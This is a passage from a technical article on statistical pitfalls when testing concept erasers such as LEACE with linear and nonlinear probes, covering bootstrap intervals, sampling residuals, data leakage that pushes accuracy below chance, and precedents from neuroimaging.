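Medical statisticians face a similar choice with propensity scores, which estimate how likely each patient was to receive a treatment. *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (2025) found that bootstraps that re-estimated these scores in every resample had the most reliable coverage.

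With probes and erasers, however, refitting on each resample also shifts the centre of the interval. A resample of 10,000 examples adds its own sampling error to that of the original sample, so a probe or eraser fitted on it performs as if it had been fitted on 5,000 independent examples. This extra noise makes the probe detect less of the remaining concept information and makes the eraser leave more of it behind.

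| Samples drawn with replacement | Typical accuracy across resamples |
|---|---|
| Test only | 57.8% |
| Test and probe-fitting, with a new probe | 56.4% |
| Test and eraser-fitting, with a new eraser and probe | 62.5% |
| All three, with a new eraser and probe | 60.9% |

The percentiles in the last three rows would be in the wrong place, although their spread would be roughly right. A simple correction is to build the interval around the original 57.8%, using the standard deviation of the refitted scores. Lu's percentile intervals fit this pattern. In 15 of the 16 AUROC intervals in the main results, the side nearer to 0.5 is longer, as one would expect if refitting on resamples weakened the directions. Some of the asymmetry may come from AUROC itself, whose distribution is skewed near its limits.

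### Resampling the eraser-fitting sample

Bootstrapping the sample used to fit the eraser, as someone might do without enough labelled data for a separate test, can give an interval with no width. LEACE makes the class means equal on that sample, so the best linear probe is constant and scores exactly 50%. If the probe stays frozen, its AUROC is 0.5 in every resample. André and colleagues warn that such intervals leave out the uncertainty about unseen data.

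Training a new probe on each resample produces the opposite error.

1. In a resample, some examples appear several times and others not at all, so the class means are no longer equal.
2. In each of the 767 remaining dimensions, the difference between them has a variance of about 4/10,000. As with the residual, this gives a length of about 0.554.
3. A class-mean probe trained on the resample points exactly along this difference. Scored on the same resample, it has an accuracy of about Φ(0.554/2), or 61%.

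The percentile interval would run from roughly 60% to 62%, excluding the 50% that the original sample gives.

The resamples would give 61% even if the labels had been random from the start and new data contained nothing for a probe to find, so the 61% doesn't measure leakage. It matches the best accuracy that any linear probe could reach on new data in the running example because the residual and the resampling error have the same expected length.

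Two other fixes also fail. Refitting the eraser on each resample makes the class means equal again, so every score returns to 50%. Scoring the probe on the examples left out of the resample lowers accuracy to about 39%, because the class means of those examples differ in the opposite direction. The bootstrap therefore has to resample data that was not used to fit the eraser.

### Duplicates in both training and test data

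Resampling before splitting causes a different error. Suppose someone pools the 10,000 probe-fitting and 2,000 test examples, draws 12,000 with replacement, and then divides them into 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. About 57% of the test examples will have an exact copy in the training data.

Resampling the data before splitting it can put copies of a held-out example in the training set. Each copy pulls the probe's weights slightly towards that example, which makes the probe more likely to classify it correctly. With 767 dimensions, this raises the expected accuracy from 57.8% to about 62%. If the eraser had removed the concept perfectly, the probe would score about 57% instead of 50%. Splitting first and resampling within each part avoids the problem.

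Datasets can also contain duplicates before any resampling. Lu's 17,856 film questions included only 17,518 different ones, partly because the source repeated some entries. Lu kept identical questions together in both cross-validation and the bootstrap by putting them in the same group.

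## What the gap between fitting and held-out accuracy shows

In the running example, a linear class-mean probe can have three different accuracies after LEACE, depending on the data we fit and score it on.

| Probe fitted on | Scored on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser-fitting sample | Eraser-fitting sample | 50.0% |
| Probe-fitting sample | Probe-fitting sample | 65.2% |
| Probe-fitting sample | Test sample | 57.8% |

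Two gaps in this table are easy to confuse. The *eraser gap*, between 50.0% and 57.8%, arises because the eraser equalises the class means only on its own 10,000 examples. The *probe gap*, between the same probe's scores of 65.2% and 57.8%, arises because the probe has fitted chance patterns in its training examples.

Fitting the eraser on more data narrows the eraser gap. Fitting the probe on more data narrows the probe gap but widens the eraser gap, because a better probe detects more of the concept information that the eraser left behind. The eraser gap matters whenever someone fits an eraser on labelled data and applies it to unlabelled data, the use *LEACE* describes.

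### The size of the residual

He and colleagues estimate how much of the concept survives when the eraser is fitted on a finite sample. Let Δ be the true difference between the class means in whitened coordinates, n the number of examples used to fit the eraser, and p the share of those examples that are positive.

1. The eraser works from an estimate, Δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. In each dimension, the two class means have variances of about 1/(np) and 1/(n(1 − p)). Their difference therefore has a variance of 1/(np(1 − p)).
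2. The eraser deletes the direction of Δ + ξ. In the d − 1 dimensions that it keeps, nothing remains of this sum, so whatever remains of Δ must equal what remains of −ξ.
3. The residual is therefore the sampling error in the d − 1 remaining dimensions, and its squared length is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

This result does not depend on the strength of the original signal. A stronger signal makes the eraser's estimate of the direction more accurate, but the same angular error then leaves more of the signal behind, and the two effects cancel. In the running example, the squared length of the leftover signal is 767/(10,000 × 0.25), or 0.307, which limits a linear probe to an accuracy of at most 60.9%, or an AUROC of 0.65.

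The cancellation fails when the signal is weak, because an eraser cannot leave more signal than was originally there. If δ is the original distance between the means and e² is the squared length from the formula, the squared residual is δ²e²/(δ² + e²), by the geometry of the triangle. The last column of the table uses this correction with δ = 2.

| Eraser-fitting examples | Squared residual, strong signal | Best AUROC, strong signal | Best accuracy, strong signal | Best accuracy, original distance of 2 |
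|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 0.89 | 80.9% | 74.5% |
| 2,500 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.307 | 0.65 | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| 40,000 | 0.077 | 0.58 | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| 160,000 | 0.019 | 0.54 | 52.8% | 52.8% |

Once the leak is small, halving it takes four times as many examples. Bringing the best linear accuracy within two points of chance would take about 305,000 examples. Having fewer dimensions also reduces the leak. With 64 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the best linear accuracy would be 53.2%.

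A rare concept leaves a larger residual. The chest X-ray study fitted each eraser on roughly 11,000 images, slightly more than in the running example, but only 7.4% of them showed a chest tube. The formula gives a limiting AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.65.

When a concept is very weak, the eraser may delete an almost random direction. Suppose the original class means are only 0.1 apart, and the best probe on unedited data scores 52.0%. An eraser fitted on 10,000 examples leaves nearly all of this difference, and the best accuracy still rounds to 52.0%. On the examples used to fit the eraser, however, a class-mean probe would score about 61% before erasure and 50% after it, so the removal would look complete.

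A residual can also remain after an eraser deletes one direction, even when the concept occupies only one. In a simulation of this case, *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) found that deleting a direction estimated from a sample could leave a new probe with substantial access to the concept. A new probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the network stores the concept in several places.

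### The eraser gap in CelebA

In their experiment with CelebA photographs, He and colleagues measured the eraser gap. They chose 34 attributes that each appear in at least 5% of images, such as eyeglasses or heavy make-up, and fixed 100 pairs, each with one attribute to erase and one permitted attribute. Of these pairs, 85 had enough photographs of every combination of the two attributes. Among the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP had been trained to match images to text, MAE to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 by self-distillation, in which a network trains on targets from a copy of itself.

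The image counts below are approximate and follow from the proportions of the five-fold split described earlier.

| Linear probe | Images used to fit it | Images used to score it | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample probe | The eraser's 93,000 | The same 93,000 | Exactly 0.5 in all 1,700 cases |
| Held-out attacker | 23,000 of other people | 32,000 of a third group | 0.538 to 0.554, averaged by encoder |

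The 1,700 cases combine 85 pairs, four encoders and five rounds. Their agreement adds no evidence about new photographs, because the constant-probe argument guarantees the result in every case. The held-out attacker received only the erased representation, not the permitted attribute. A nonlinear attacker recovered far more information.

The residual formula gives a limit for each attribute that depends on how common the attribute is. He et al. call this limit a rough upper reference because an attacker has to estimate the residual's direction from its own data. A class-mean attacker with a quarter as many images as the eraser would keep only √(1/5), or about 45%, of the available separation.

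| Share of images with the attribute | Limiting AUROC | Expected AUROC with 23,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.551 | 0.523 |
| 20% | 0.564 | 0.529 |
| 10% | 0.585 | 0.538 |
| 5% | 0.616 | 0.552 |

The observed averages have the predicted order of magnitude, but in the last column they match only the values for the rarest attributes. The most likely reason for the excess is that the calculation treats all photographs as independent, although CelebA has about 20 per person. A correlation of 0.1 between photographs of the same person would raise the expected AUROC for an attribute with 20% prevalence from 0.529 to about 0.549. Real representations also don't follow the Gaussian class distributions the formula assumes, so the comparison supports sampling error as the main cause but doesn't prove it.

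### Why the probe gap does not measure information

The gap between a probe's fitting accuracy and its held-out accuracy is wider when there is no concept information left to find, so a wide gap is not a sign that the probe has found something real but unstable.

Let r be the length of the residual and m the number of probe-fitting examples. A class-mean probe points along the sum of the residual and a sampling error whose squared length is about e² = 4(d − 1)/m. Along this direction, the class means of the training examples differ by the length of the sum, √(r² + e²). The class means of new examples differ by only r²/√(r² + e²), by the geometry described earlier. In each case, the accuracy is Φ of half the distance.

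| Probe-fitting examples | With the residual: fitting / held-out | Gap | With no information: fitting / held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.1% / 53.3% | 28.8 points | 80.9% / 50.0% | 30.9 points |
| 10,000 | 65.2% / 57.8% | 7.4 points | 60.9% / 50.0% | 10.9 points |
| 100,000 | 61.4% / 60.4% | 1.0 point | 53.5% / 50.0% | 3.5 points |

The gap shrinks from 28.8 points to 1.0 as the probe gets more data, even though the representations are the same in every row, so its size mainly reflects the number of examples per dimension. The same calculation for a balanced CelebA attribute gives an attacker an AUROC of 0.61 on its 23,000 training images, but the attacker would reach 0.60 on those images even if the eraser had left no information about the attribute.

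Together, the two accuracies give an estimate of the best accuracy any linear probe could reach, although the difference between them is uninformative. The calculation uses z, the value for which Φ(z) equals a given accuracy. For 65.2% and 57.8%, z is 0.392 and 0.196. The square root of their product is 0.277, and Φ(0.277) gives an estimate of 60.9%. The method works because the factor √(r² + e²) cancels in the product. It requires a class-mean probe and whitened data. With 1,000 probe-fitting examples, noise of one standard error in the held-out score would move the estimate to about 59% or 62%.

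With flexible probes, good fitting scores are often misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 small neural networks to read answers from language models' representations. Of these probes, 591 placed the right answer among their top ten guesses for at least 95% of the training examples, but 426 of those 591 did so for fewer than half of the test examples. Training scores alone would therefore have overstated how much information most of the 591 probes could find in new data.

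Fitting accuracy is more useful when compared with the fitting accuracy on shuffled labels. In the running example, the true labels give 65.2% and shuffled labels average 60.9%, varying by roughly half a point between shuffles. The excess of about four points is much larger than that variation, so it is evidence of a leak. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same comparison for held-out accuracy, using the label-shuffling test described earlier. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the broader view in probe research that an accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control.

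A class-mean probe fitted on the eraser's own sample scores 50% on the true labels and about 61% on shuffled labels, because the eraser has equalised the class means for the true labels but not for random ones. When true labels are harder to fit than random ones, the probe and the eraser were almost certainly fitted on some of the same examples.

### When a probe can fit any labels

Fitting accuracy loses even this limited value when there are about as many dimensions as examples. If a flat boundary can separate the two classes in the training data, an unpenalised logistic regression reaches 100% and its weights grow without limit. With enough dimensions, such a boundary exists for almost any set of labels.

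In the 1960s, Thomas Cover calculated the chance that a linear boundary can perfectly separate examples labeled by fair coin tosses. For 767 dimensions and an intercept, it equals the chance of getting at most 767 heads in one toss fewer than the number of examples. This is 99.99% for 1,400 examples, exactly 50% for 1,536 and below 0.01% for 1,700. A perfect fit is therefore uninformative unless the probe has at least two examples per dimension.

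Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended this result to logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and labels that may depend on them. A real signal and class imbalance both make separation easier. When 90% of labels belong to one class, random labels become separable once the number of dimensions exceeds 25.5% of the number of examples. In simulations with 4,000 examples, they always found a separating boundary when this ratio was above 28% and never found one when it was below 24%. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) summarises later work that extended the theory to some non-Gaussian inputs.

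The chest X-ray attackers had roughly 2,800 examples, which is below this threshold. Candès and Sur's formula puts it at about 3,600 for 767 dimensions when 7.4% of images are positive. An unpenalised linear attacker could therefore probably have fitted any assignment of chest-tube labels perfectly. Training accuracy would then have been 100% for both true and shuffled labels, so only held-out data could distinguish them. Standardising the dimensions would not have helped, because rescaling or rotating the data cannot remove a boundary that separates the classes.

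Nonlinear probes can fit arbitrary labels on far more examples than linear probes can. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) restates the known result that deep networks can fit any set of random labels. Even a network with random hidden weights and a trained output layer can do so if its hidden layer is wide enough.

With enough examples, however, high fitting accuracy does become evidence that the representation contains information about the labels. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a probe's weights can hold only a limited number of bits, so they cannot record an unlimited number of random labels. If a small probe fits a very large sample well, the representation must have supplied some of the information.

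The argument is sound, but the limit it sets is loose. At 32 bits per weight, the running example's probe could store about 24,600 bits, more than the 10,000 needed to record every label, so the bound allows even 100% accuracy. With a million examples, the bound would still allow 59% accuracy on random labels, while a class-mean probe would reach 51.1%. Refitting on shuffled labels gives a much tighter baseline.

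### Failure to fit as evidence of erasure

A probe's failure to fit its training data might be more informative than its success. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) make this argument for Obliviator, an eraser that trains a series of small networks to remove both linear and nonlinear information. They reason that a sufficiently flexible classifier can normally overfit, so if it cannot fit even its training data, examples of the two classes must lie on top of one another.

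Akbari and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of biographies, with gender as the concept and a network with five hidden layers as the probe. As the erasure progressed, both training and test accuracy fell, and training accuracy came close to chance. They add that a finite set of points in many dimensions is unlikely to overlap so closely that no classifier could fit it. The result therefore depends on choosing a probe with a reasonable degree of flexibility.

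A low fitting accuracy is informative because fitting accuracy is an approximate ceiling on how well any linear probe could do on new data. The best linear classifier for the population would score about as well on the probe-fitting sample as on any other fresh sample, and a linear probe that fits this sample as well as possible must score at least as high on it. Held-out accuracy is a floor on the best achievable accuracy. In the running example, the ceiling is 65.2%, the floor is 57.8%, and the true limit is 60.9%. If both the ceiling and the floor were close to 50%, any linear leak would have to be small.

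The ceiling holds only if the eraser was not trained on the probe's examples. A learned eraser such as Obliviator, like LEACE, could mix the classes more thoroughly among its own training examples than among other examples. The shuffled-label comparison would detect this. If the five-layer network fit random labels on the same examples better than the true ones, its failure on the true labels would be partly due to the eraser's overfitting.

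Training also has to reach the best fit, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. Akbari and colleagues saw it fail when they tested a single-step version of their eraser. Their neural-network probes scored at chance, while a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel still reached around 80%. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks matched the support vector machine, which showed that the information had still been there and the networks had only had trouble learning to use it.

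Complete erasure does not imply low fitting accuracy either. In the running example, a probe fitted on 10,000 examples with no information left still scores 60.9% on them. Suppose another eraser deletes 766 of the remaining 767 dimensions and keeps only the one along the residual. A probe then scores about 60.9% on both its training data and new data. The two representations have the same fitting accuracy, even though the first contains no information about the concept and the second contains all that LEACE left. Their held-out accuracies differ, at 50.0% for the first and 60.9% for the second.

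For this reason, fitting accuracy may fall during erasure only because the eraser has reduced the number of useful dimensions. Repeating the fit with shuffled labels at each stage would separate this effect from a loss of concept information. Varying the size of the probe would also help. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for models that control robots, comparing true and shuffled labels for networks of increasing width. A probe that is too small may miss the concept, while one that is too large may fit both sets of labels perfectly, so the comparison is informative at sizes between these extremes.

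### Sampling error or a changed population

An eraser gap can also arise because the new data come from a different population. In that case, fitting the eraser on more data from the original population would not close the gap.

Fitting erasers on increasing amounts of data while keeping the probe-fitting and test samples fixed can distinguish this from sampling error. The table gives the best possible linear accuracy when the original means are 2 apart. In its last column, the line between the class means turns 14.5 degrees in the new population, as in the earlier example of a new domain.

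| Eraser-fitting examples | Same population | Changed population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60.5% | 64.1% |
| 40,000 | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| 160,000 | 52.8% | 60.2% |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 59.9% |

With 10,000 examples, either sampling error or a changed population could explain an accuracy in the low sixties. As the eraser is fitted on more examples, sampling error shrinks but the effect of the changed population remains. The additional examples must come from new people, though, because more photographs of the same people would leave a similar plateau even if the population hadn't changed.

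A more direct check is to apply the same eraser to fresh probe and test samples from the original population. If the leakage is just as large, a changed population is not needed to explain it. If the leakage is much smaller, one can fit a second eraser of the same size on separate data from the new population. A large drop in leakage would confirm that the concept's direction had changed.

He and colleagues used a related check on the X-rays. They refitted each eraser on data that included the test images but not the attacker's training images. Because all the images came from one hospital and the split was by patient, this mainly removed sampling error. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker's AUROC after the diagnosis-specific variant of LEACE fell from 0.651 to 0.502. Sampling error therefore explained almost all of the leak, which is plausible because the original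 eraser was fitted on only about 100 images with a chest tube from that group. After ordinary LEACE, the AUROC fell from 0.608 to 0.564. Much of that leak remained because LEACE equalises the means over all patients, not among those with the same diagnosis.

The residual formula can also reveal when sampling error is too small to explain a result. Naowarat and colleagues found 58.6% gender accuracy in pre-trained BERT after LEACE, against a majority share of 53.5%. For Gaussian classes, this would require a squared residual of about 0.17, which is roughly what an eraser fitted on 18,000 independent biographies would leave. The dataset's usual training split has roughly 250,000, so sampling error alone probably does not explain the result. The splits may differ, or the probe may use differences in the shape of the classes. Fitting erasers on different fractions of the training split would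 help identify the cause.

The last table lists the patterns for a balanced two-class concept and a linear probe. The percentages come from the running example and will differ with other sample sizes.

| Accuracy pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe fitted and scored on the eraser's data beats 50% | A software error or too little numerical precision | Compare the class means on that sample, in double precision |
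| Fitting and held-out accuracy are both almost exactly 50% | The probe has used the eraser's examples, or it has barely trained | Refit on shuffled labels: about 61% points to shared examples, about 50% to a poorly trained probe |
| Fitting 61%, held-out 50% | The probe fits noise and has found no leak | Add probe-fitting examples and compare the interval with the chosen margin |
| Fitting 100%, held-out near 50% | Too few examples per dimension | Add examples or strengthen the penalty |
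| Fitting 65%, held-out 58% | A residual from the eraser's finite sample | Compare with the residual formula, then enlarge the eraser-fitting sample |
| Held-out accuracy levels off above 50% as the eraser-fitting sample grows | A changed population, or more examples from the same few people | Test the eraser on fresh data from the original population, and add new people |
| Held-out accuracy is about the same as before erasure | Someone applied the wrong eraser, or the concept was too weak to estimate | Confirm the layer and the labels, then compare the original distance with the expected sampling error |
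| Held-out accuracy is clearly below 50% | The eraser may have used the test examples | Trace which examples each step used |

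## Why held-out accuracy can fall below chance

A probe that has learned nothing could plausibly score 48% on 2,000 balanced test examples, but 29% would be 19 standard errors below chance. A score that low means the probe learned something in training that is systematically wrong for the test data. The most misleading cause is fitting the eraser on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets.

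### How the class means cancel

Suppose we have only 10,000 data points from the running example, half from each class. We fit LEACE on all of them, then split the erased data into 8,000 points for training the probe and 2,000 for testing it, with the classes balanced in both parts. Let D₁ be the difference between the class means in the training part, and D₂ the difference in the test part.

1. The class-mean difference over the whole dataset is the weighted average 0.8 D₁ + 0.2 D₂. LEACE has made it zero, so D₂ = −4 D₁. The test part's difference is the training part's difference reversed and multiplied by the ratio of their sizes.
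2. In each of the 767 remaining dimensions, D₁ − D₂ has a variance of 4/8,000 + 4/2,000 = 0.0025 from sampling alone. Since D₁ − D₂ equals 5 D₁, D₁ has a variance of 0.0025/25 = 0.0001.
3. Over 767 dimensions, the squared length of D₁ is about 0.0767, so its length is 0.277. D₂ is four times as long, or 1.108.
4. A class-mean probe points along D₁. Along that line the test classes are 1.108 apart in the wrong order, so held-out accuracy is Φ(−1.108/2), or 29%.

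A least-squares probe would score about 30%. Cross-validation doesn't help, because every fold has the same problem, and smaller test folds make it worse.

| Share held out for testing | Fitting accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| 20% | 55.5% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 53.7% | 20.3% |
| 1% | 51.1% | 0.3% |

Fitting a preprocessing step on all the data is often harmless, which may be why people do it with erasers. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that fitting a scaler before the split made practically no difference to AUROC across 2,047 tabular datasets. But an eraser, unlike a scaler, uses the labels, so this result doesn't necessarily apply to erasers.

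### Why 29% is not a good result

The derivation does not depend on how strong the concept was, so the probe would still have scored 29% if the labels had been assigned by coin toss.

The score also gives little information about what an attacker could do. A probe trained on 10,000 new examples passed through the same eraser would reach 57.8% on further new data. The probe that scored 29% would score about 50% there, because D₁ reflects how the examples happened to be split and has no systematic relation to the residual. Reversing that probe's predictions would give 71% on this test part but still about 50% on new examples.

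Researchers are used to suspecting scores that are too good. In *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), batch-correcting the whole dataset before cross-validation produced an AUROC of 0.995, which the researchers recognised as leakage and discarded. In an erasure experiment, researchers hope for a low score, so a mistake that lowers it is easier to miss. Avitan and colleagues guard against this in part by choosing among edits by how far probe accuracy falls above or below the majority share, so 29% on a balanced binary concept would count as 21 points of error. They also fit their erasers only on the training split.

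A score of exactly 50% is harder to recognize as an error. Suppose the probe trains on 10,000 separate examples, as it should, but the 2,000 test examples come from the sample used to fit the eraser. The probe finds the real residual, which would give it 57.8% accuracy on new data. But the test examples are a random part of a sample whose class means are equal, so on average the classes do not differ along the probe's direction, and the score is 50%.

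The cancellation can also hide a nonlinear leak. Suppose the probe in the 80/20 split also receives a nonlinear feature that LEACE has not equalised. The feature is normally distributed with variance one in each class, and its class means are 0.554 apart, so on its own it would give 60.9% accuracy. A class-mean probe that combines it with the other 767 dimensions scores 50%, because the reversed means in those dimensions cancel the feature's contribution.

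One check is to pool the probe's training and test examples after erasure and compute the difference between the class means. If it is zero apart from rounding, the eraser was almost certainly fitted on exactly those examples. A more general check is to shuffle the labels of the whole dataset and rerun everything, starting with the eraser. The scores should average 50%, but they average 29% when the eraser is fitted on the pooled examples. Shuffling only the probe's training labels won't reveal the mistake, because the scores then average 50% with or without it. The immunotherapy researchers shuffled all the labels and repeated their feature selection and batch correction inside every fold of every shuffled run.

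### Truth probes on a balanced dataset

Below-chance scores can occur without any eraser if a dataset's design forces some relation to cancel. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B, including probes that separated true statements about city locations from false ones. One dataset had 1,500 statements and a second had 1,500 negated ones. Each representation had 5,120 dimensions. Marks trained the probes on 80% of each dataset and scored them on the rest. Some scores fell below 50% when he repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and a reader asked how this could happen.

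Marks suggested that a probe might learn an accidental pattern, such as statements about India being true more often than not in the training set. Since the full dataset had no such pattern, the test set had to have the opposite one. Another participant gave the example of ten statements about India, five of them true. If eight go into the training set and five of those are true, both statements left for testing are false. With 2,400 training statements and 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can easily learn such accidental patterns.

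The negated statements probably made the effect stronger. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so a probe that has memorised a city as "true" from one of them will tend to be wrong about the other when it is in the test set.

Marks and the reader agreed that dependence between the training and test examples could explain the scores. He then reran the probes on 10,000 inputs, each consisting of randomly generated text, a likely or unlikely next word, "true" or "false", and "banana" or "shed". He presented the rerun mainly as a check that scores far below 50% do not appear with a larger dataset. But the rerun changed both the design and the size of the dataset, so it cannot separate their effects. Independence probably mattered more, because 8,000 training examples would still be fewer than two per dimension, and overfitting alone doesn't push average accuracy below chance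 when the training and test examples are independent.

The reader also proposed drawing the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset, which breaks the dependence but introduces some duplicates. With an eraser fitted on the full dataset, however, sampling this way would only bring a linear probe's score back to about 50%. It would not measure the real leak.

### The precedent in neuroimaging

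Neuroscientists met the same problem when removing confounds from brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, so to find out what else in the scans predicted gender, they regressed brain size out of every voxel (a small cube of the image) using all 217 people before cross-validating a linear classifier. The classifier scored significantly below chance in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of grey matter.

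Their explanation is similar to the one about cancelling means. Regression on the whole dataset makes the correlations between voxels and gender smaller than sampling error alone would produce. A voxel that correlates positively with gender in the training set then tends to correlate negatively in the test set. Across 500 random datasets, their measure of this mismatch correlated at −0.93 with the classifier's accuracy.

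They also simulated random features and regressed out a confound that was related to the class. Accuracy fell as that relation grew stronger and as they added features, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a confound perfectly correlated with the class. Removing a perfectly correlated confound equalises the class means in every feature, so it is concept erasure on the whole dataset. For this case, the derivation above also predicts an accuracy of almost zero with 100 examples, the number they used.

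The fix was to fit the regression on the training part of each fold and apply it unchanged to the test part. Accuracy in the simulations returned to 50%, and the brain scans again predicted gender better than chance, though less well than before the correction. The 2019 journal version calls this cross-validated confound regression. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* later compared the two approaches for predicting sex from brain activity at rest and found that the within-fold version gave performance estimates closer to performance on new data.

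Testing concept erasure requires more than this remedy. Snoek and colleagues removed one variable and predicted another, so they could fit the regression and the classifier on the same training data. When the probe is trained to predict the erased concept itself, the eraser and the probe must be fitted on separate parts of the training data.

In a 2013 neuroimaging study, Todd and colleagues could no longer decode from brain activity which rule a person was following once they controlled for reaction time. Snoek and colleagues point out that this correction used the whole dataset, so the bias may have removed a real signal. A follow-up study that handled reaction time differently found widespread decoding.

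*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second, whatever the condition, so both conditions average 15. When a run in which B came first is held out, A averages 13.3 and B averages 16.7 in the other three runs, so the classifier learns that low values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 20 and B is 10, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens in every fold, so accuracy is 0%. Holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, gives 50%.

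Their general advice is to run the whole analysis on random data and on the variables of the experimental design. Running it on the trial's position instead of the brain measurement would have exposed this problem before anyone collected a scan.

### Leave-one-out testing

Class counts, like class means, can offset each other between the training and test sets, which matters for small datasets. In leave-one-out testing, the test set is a single example, and each example takes a turn. Removing a positive example leaves slightly fewer positives for training, so a probe that leans towards the average label gives that example a slightly lower score. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data, where AUROC should have been 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests, which leaned less towards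 the average, reached 0.48.

They correct this by also removing one random training example of the opposite class, which keeps the class balance the same in every round. Logistic regression then scored about 0.5 again on random data. Calculating AUROC within larger folds, as He and colleagues did, also avoids the problem.

### Erasers that read the test labels

LEACE needs labels only during fitting, but *Oracle LEACE*, a variant EleutherAI describes, also needs the label of every example it edits. For two balanced classes, it adds half of the estimated class-mean difference to each example of one class and subtracts half from each example of the other. This equalises the means with a smaller edit than ordinary LEACE, but only if the estimated difference matches the actual difference in the data being edited.

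Suppose the class means are 2 apart at one hospital and 1 apart in the same direction at another. An Oracle LEACE eraser fitted at the first hospital would move the second hospital's classes past each other, leaving them 1 apart in reverse order. On this edited data, a probe trained on the unedited data would score 30.9%, while a new probe trained on the edited data would learn the reversed order and score 69.1%. Ordinary LEACE would have deleted the direction, however far apart the classes were.

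Even within one population, sampling error can push accuracy slightly below chance. In the running example, a class-mean probe trained on the unedited eraser-fitting sample would score about 47% on test examples edited by Oracle LEACE. A probe refitted on separate examples edited the same way would score above chance, as it does after ordinary LEACE.

Because the edit depends on the label, it can also add information about the label to the representation. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values and its class means are 0.6 apart. After the edit, one class has values ending in .3 and the other in .7, so a nonlinear probe can identify the class of every example even though the means are equal. EleutherAI reports preliminary experiments in which deep networks trained on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

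One can check for this cause by applying the eraser to the test examples twice, the second time with their labels shuffled. An ordinary eraser gives the same output both times. If the output changes, the eraser is using the labels, and the test does not represent a setting where users have unlabelled data.

### A relation that reverses in the new population

Below-chance accuracy can also be a correct measurement. If a feature is positively correlated with the concept in the training population but negatively correlated in the test population, a probe that relies on it will be wrong more often than right. Jayabahu's secret-bit probes failed this way when the truth and the required answer were the same in training but opposite in the test.

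Erasure can expose such a reversal by removing the part of the concept that two populations share. Suppose the class means are 2 apart in each population, and the line between them is turned 14.5 degrees from the running example's original direction, to one side in the first population and to the other side in the second. Before erasure, the best probe from the first population scores 80.9% on the second. Deleting the original direction leaves the class means 0.5 apart in each population, but in opposite directions. The best probe from the first population then scores 40.1% on the second.

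A reversal between populations can be checked by training and testing new probes within each population, keeping the eraser's data separate. In this example, both accuracies would approach 59.9%, showing a leak in each population that the cross-population score hid. The class-mean differences in the two probe-fitting samples should also point in roughly opposite directions, if the samples are large enough to distinguish those differences from sampling error. If the within-population accuracies are also below 50%, a reversal between populations cannot be the explanation, and the next step is to trace which examples the eraser used.

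## What the linear result leaves open

If the three samples are properly separated, a well-trained linear probe that scores 50% on a large test sample is good evidence that linear classifiers cannot read the concept from the pooled data. A nonlinear classifier might still read it, as might an attacker who knows a second label for the same examples. A score above chance doesn't necessarily mean the concept itself remains, because the probe may be detecting an attribute that merely accompanies it.

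### Nonlinear information

LEACE equalises the class means and ignores every other difference between the classes. Suppose two balanced Gaussian classes have the same mean in every dimension, but in one dimension the standard deviation is 1 for the first class and 2 for the second. LEACE has nothing to remove, and logistic regression does no better than chance. Yet a classifier that picks the second class whenever the value lies more than 1.36 from the mean is right 66% of the time. If ten independent dimensions differ this way, a threshold on the sum of their squared distances from the mean is right 93% of the time.

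Real representations contain a lot of information of this kind. In their CelebA study, He and colleagues trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on the same erased photographs as the linear attacker, and averaged its predictions over three training runs. The network's average AUROC was between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the encoder, while the linear attacker's never exceeded 0.554.

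The same pattern appears in text, but it varies by concept. Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the representations of 13 language models. After LEACE, a small network's accuracy was on average 18 to 19 points above the majority share. When they also removed the two directions in which the variances of the classes differed most, the network's accuracy for sycophancy was 56.3%, against a majority share of 56.0%. For gender it was still 14.8 points above the majority share, so much of the gender information was in neither the class means nor the largest differences in variance.

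Their own eraser, MANCE++, continues from that point. It repeatedly trains a network to predict the concept, then shifts each representation to weaken the prediction, moving it only in directions in which similar unedited representations vary. This reduced the average leakage to between 0 and 1.6 points, depending on how much damage to other information the researchers allowed. The 1.6 figure is for the strictest limit and excludes six of the 39 combinations of model and concept, because every version of the edit exceeded that limit.

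### What agreement among nonlinear probes shows

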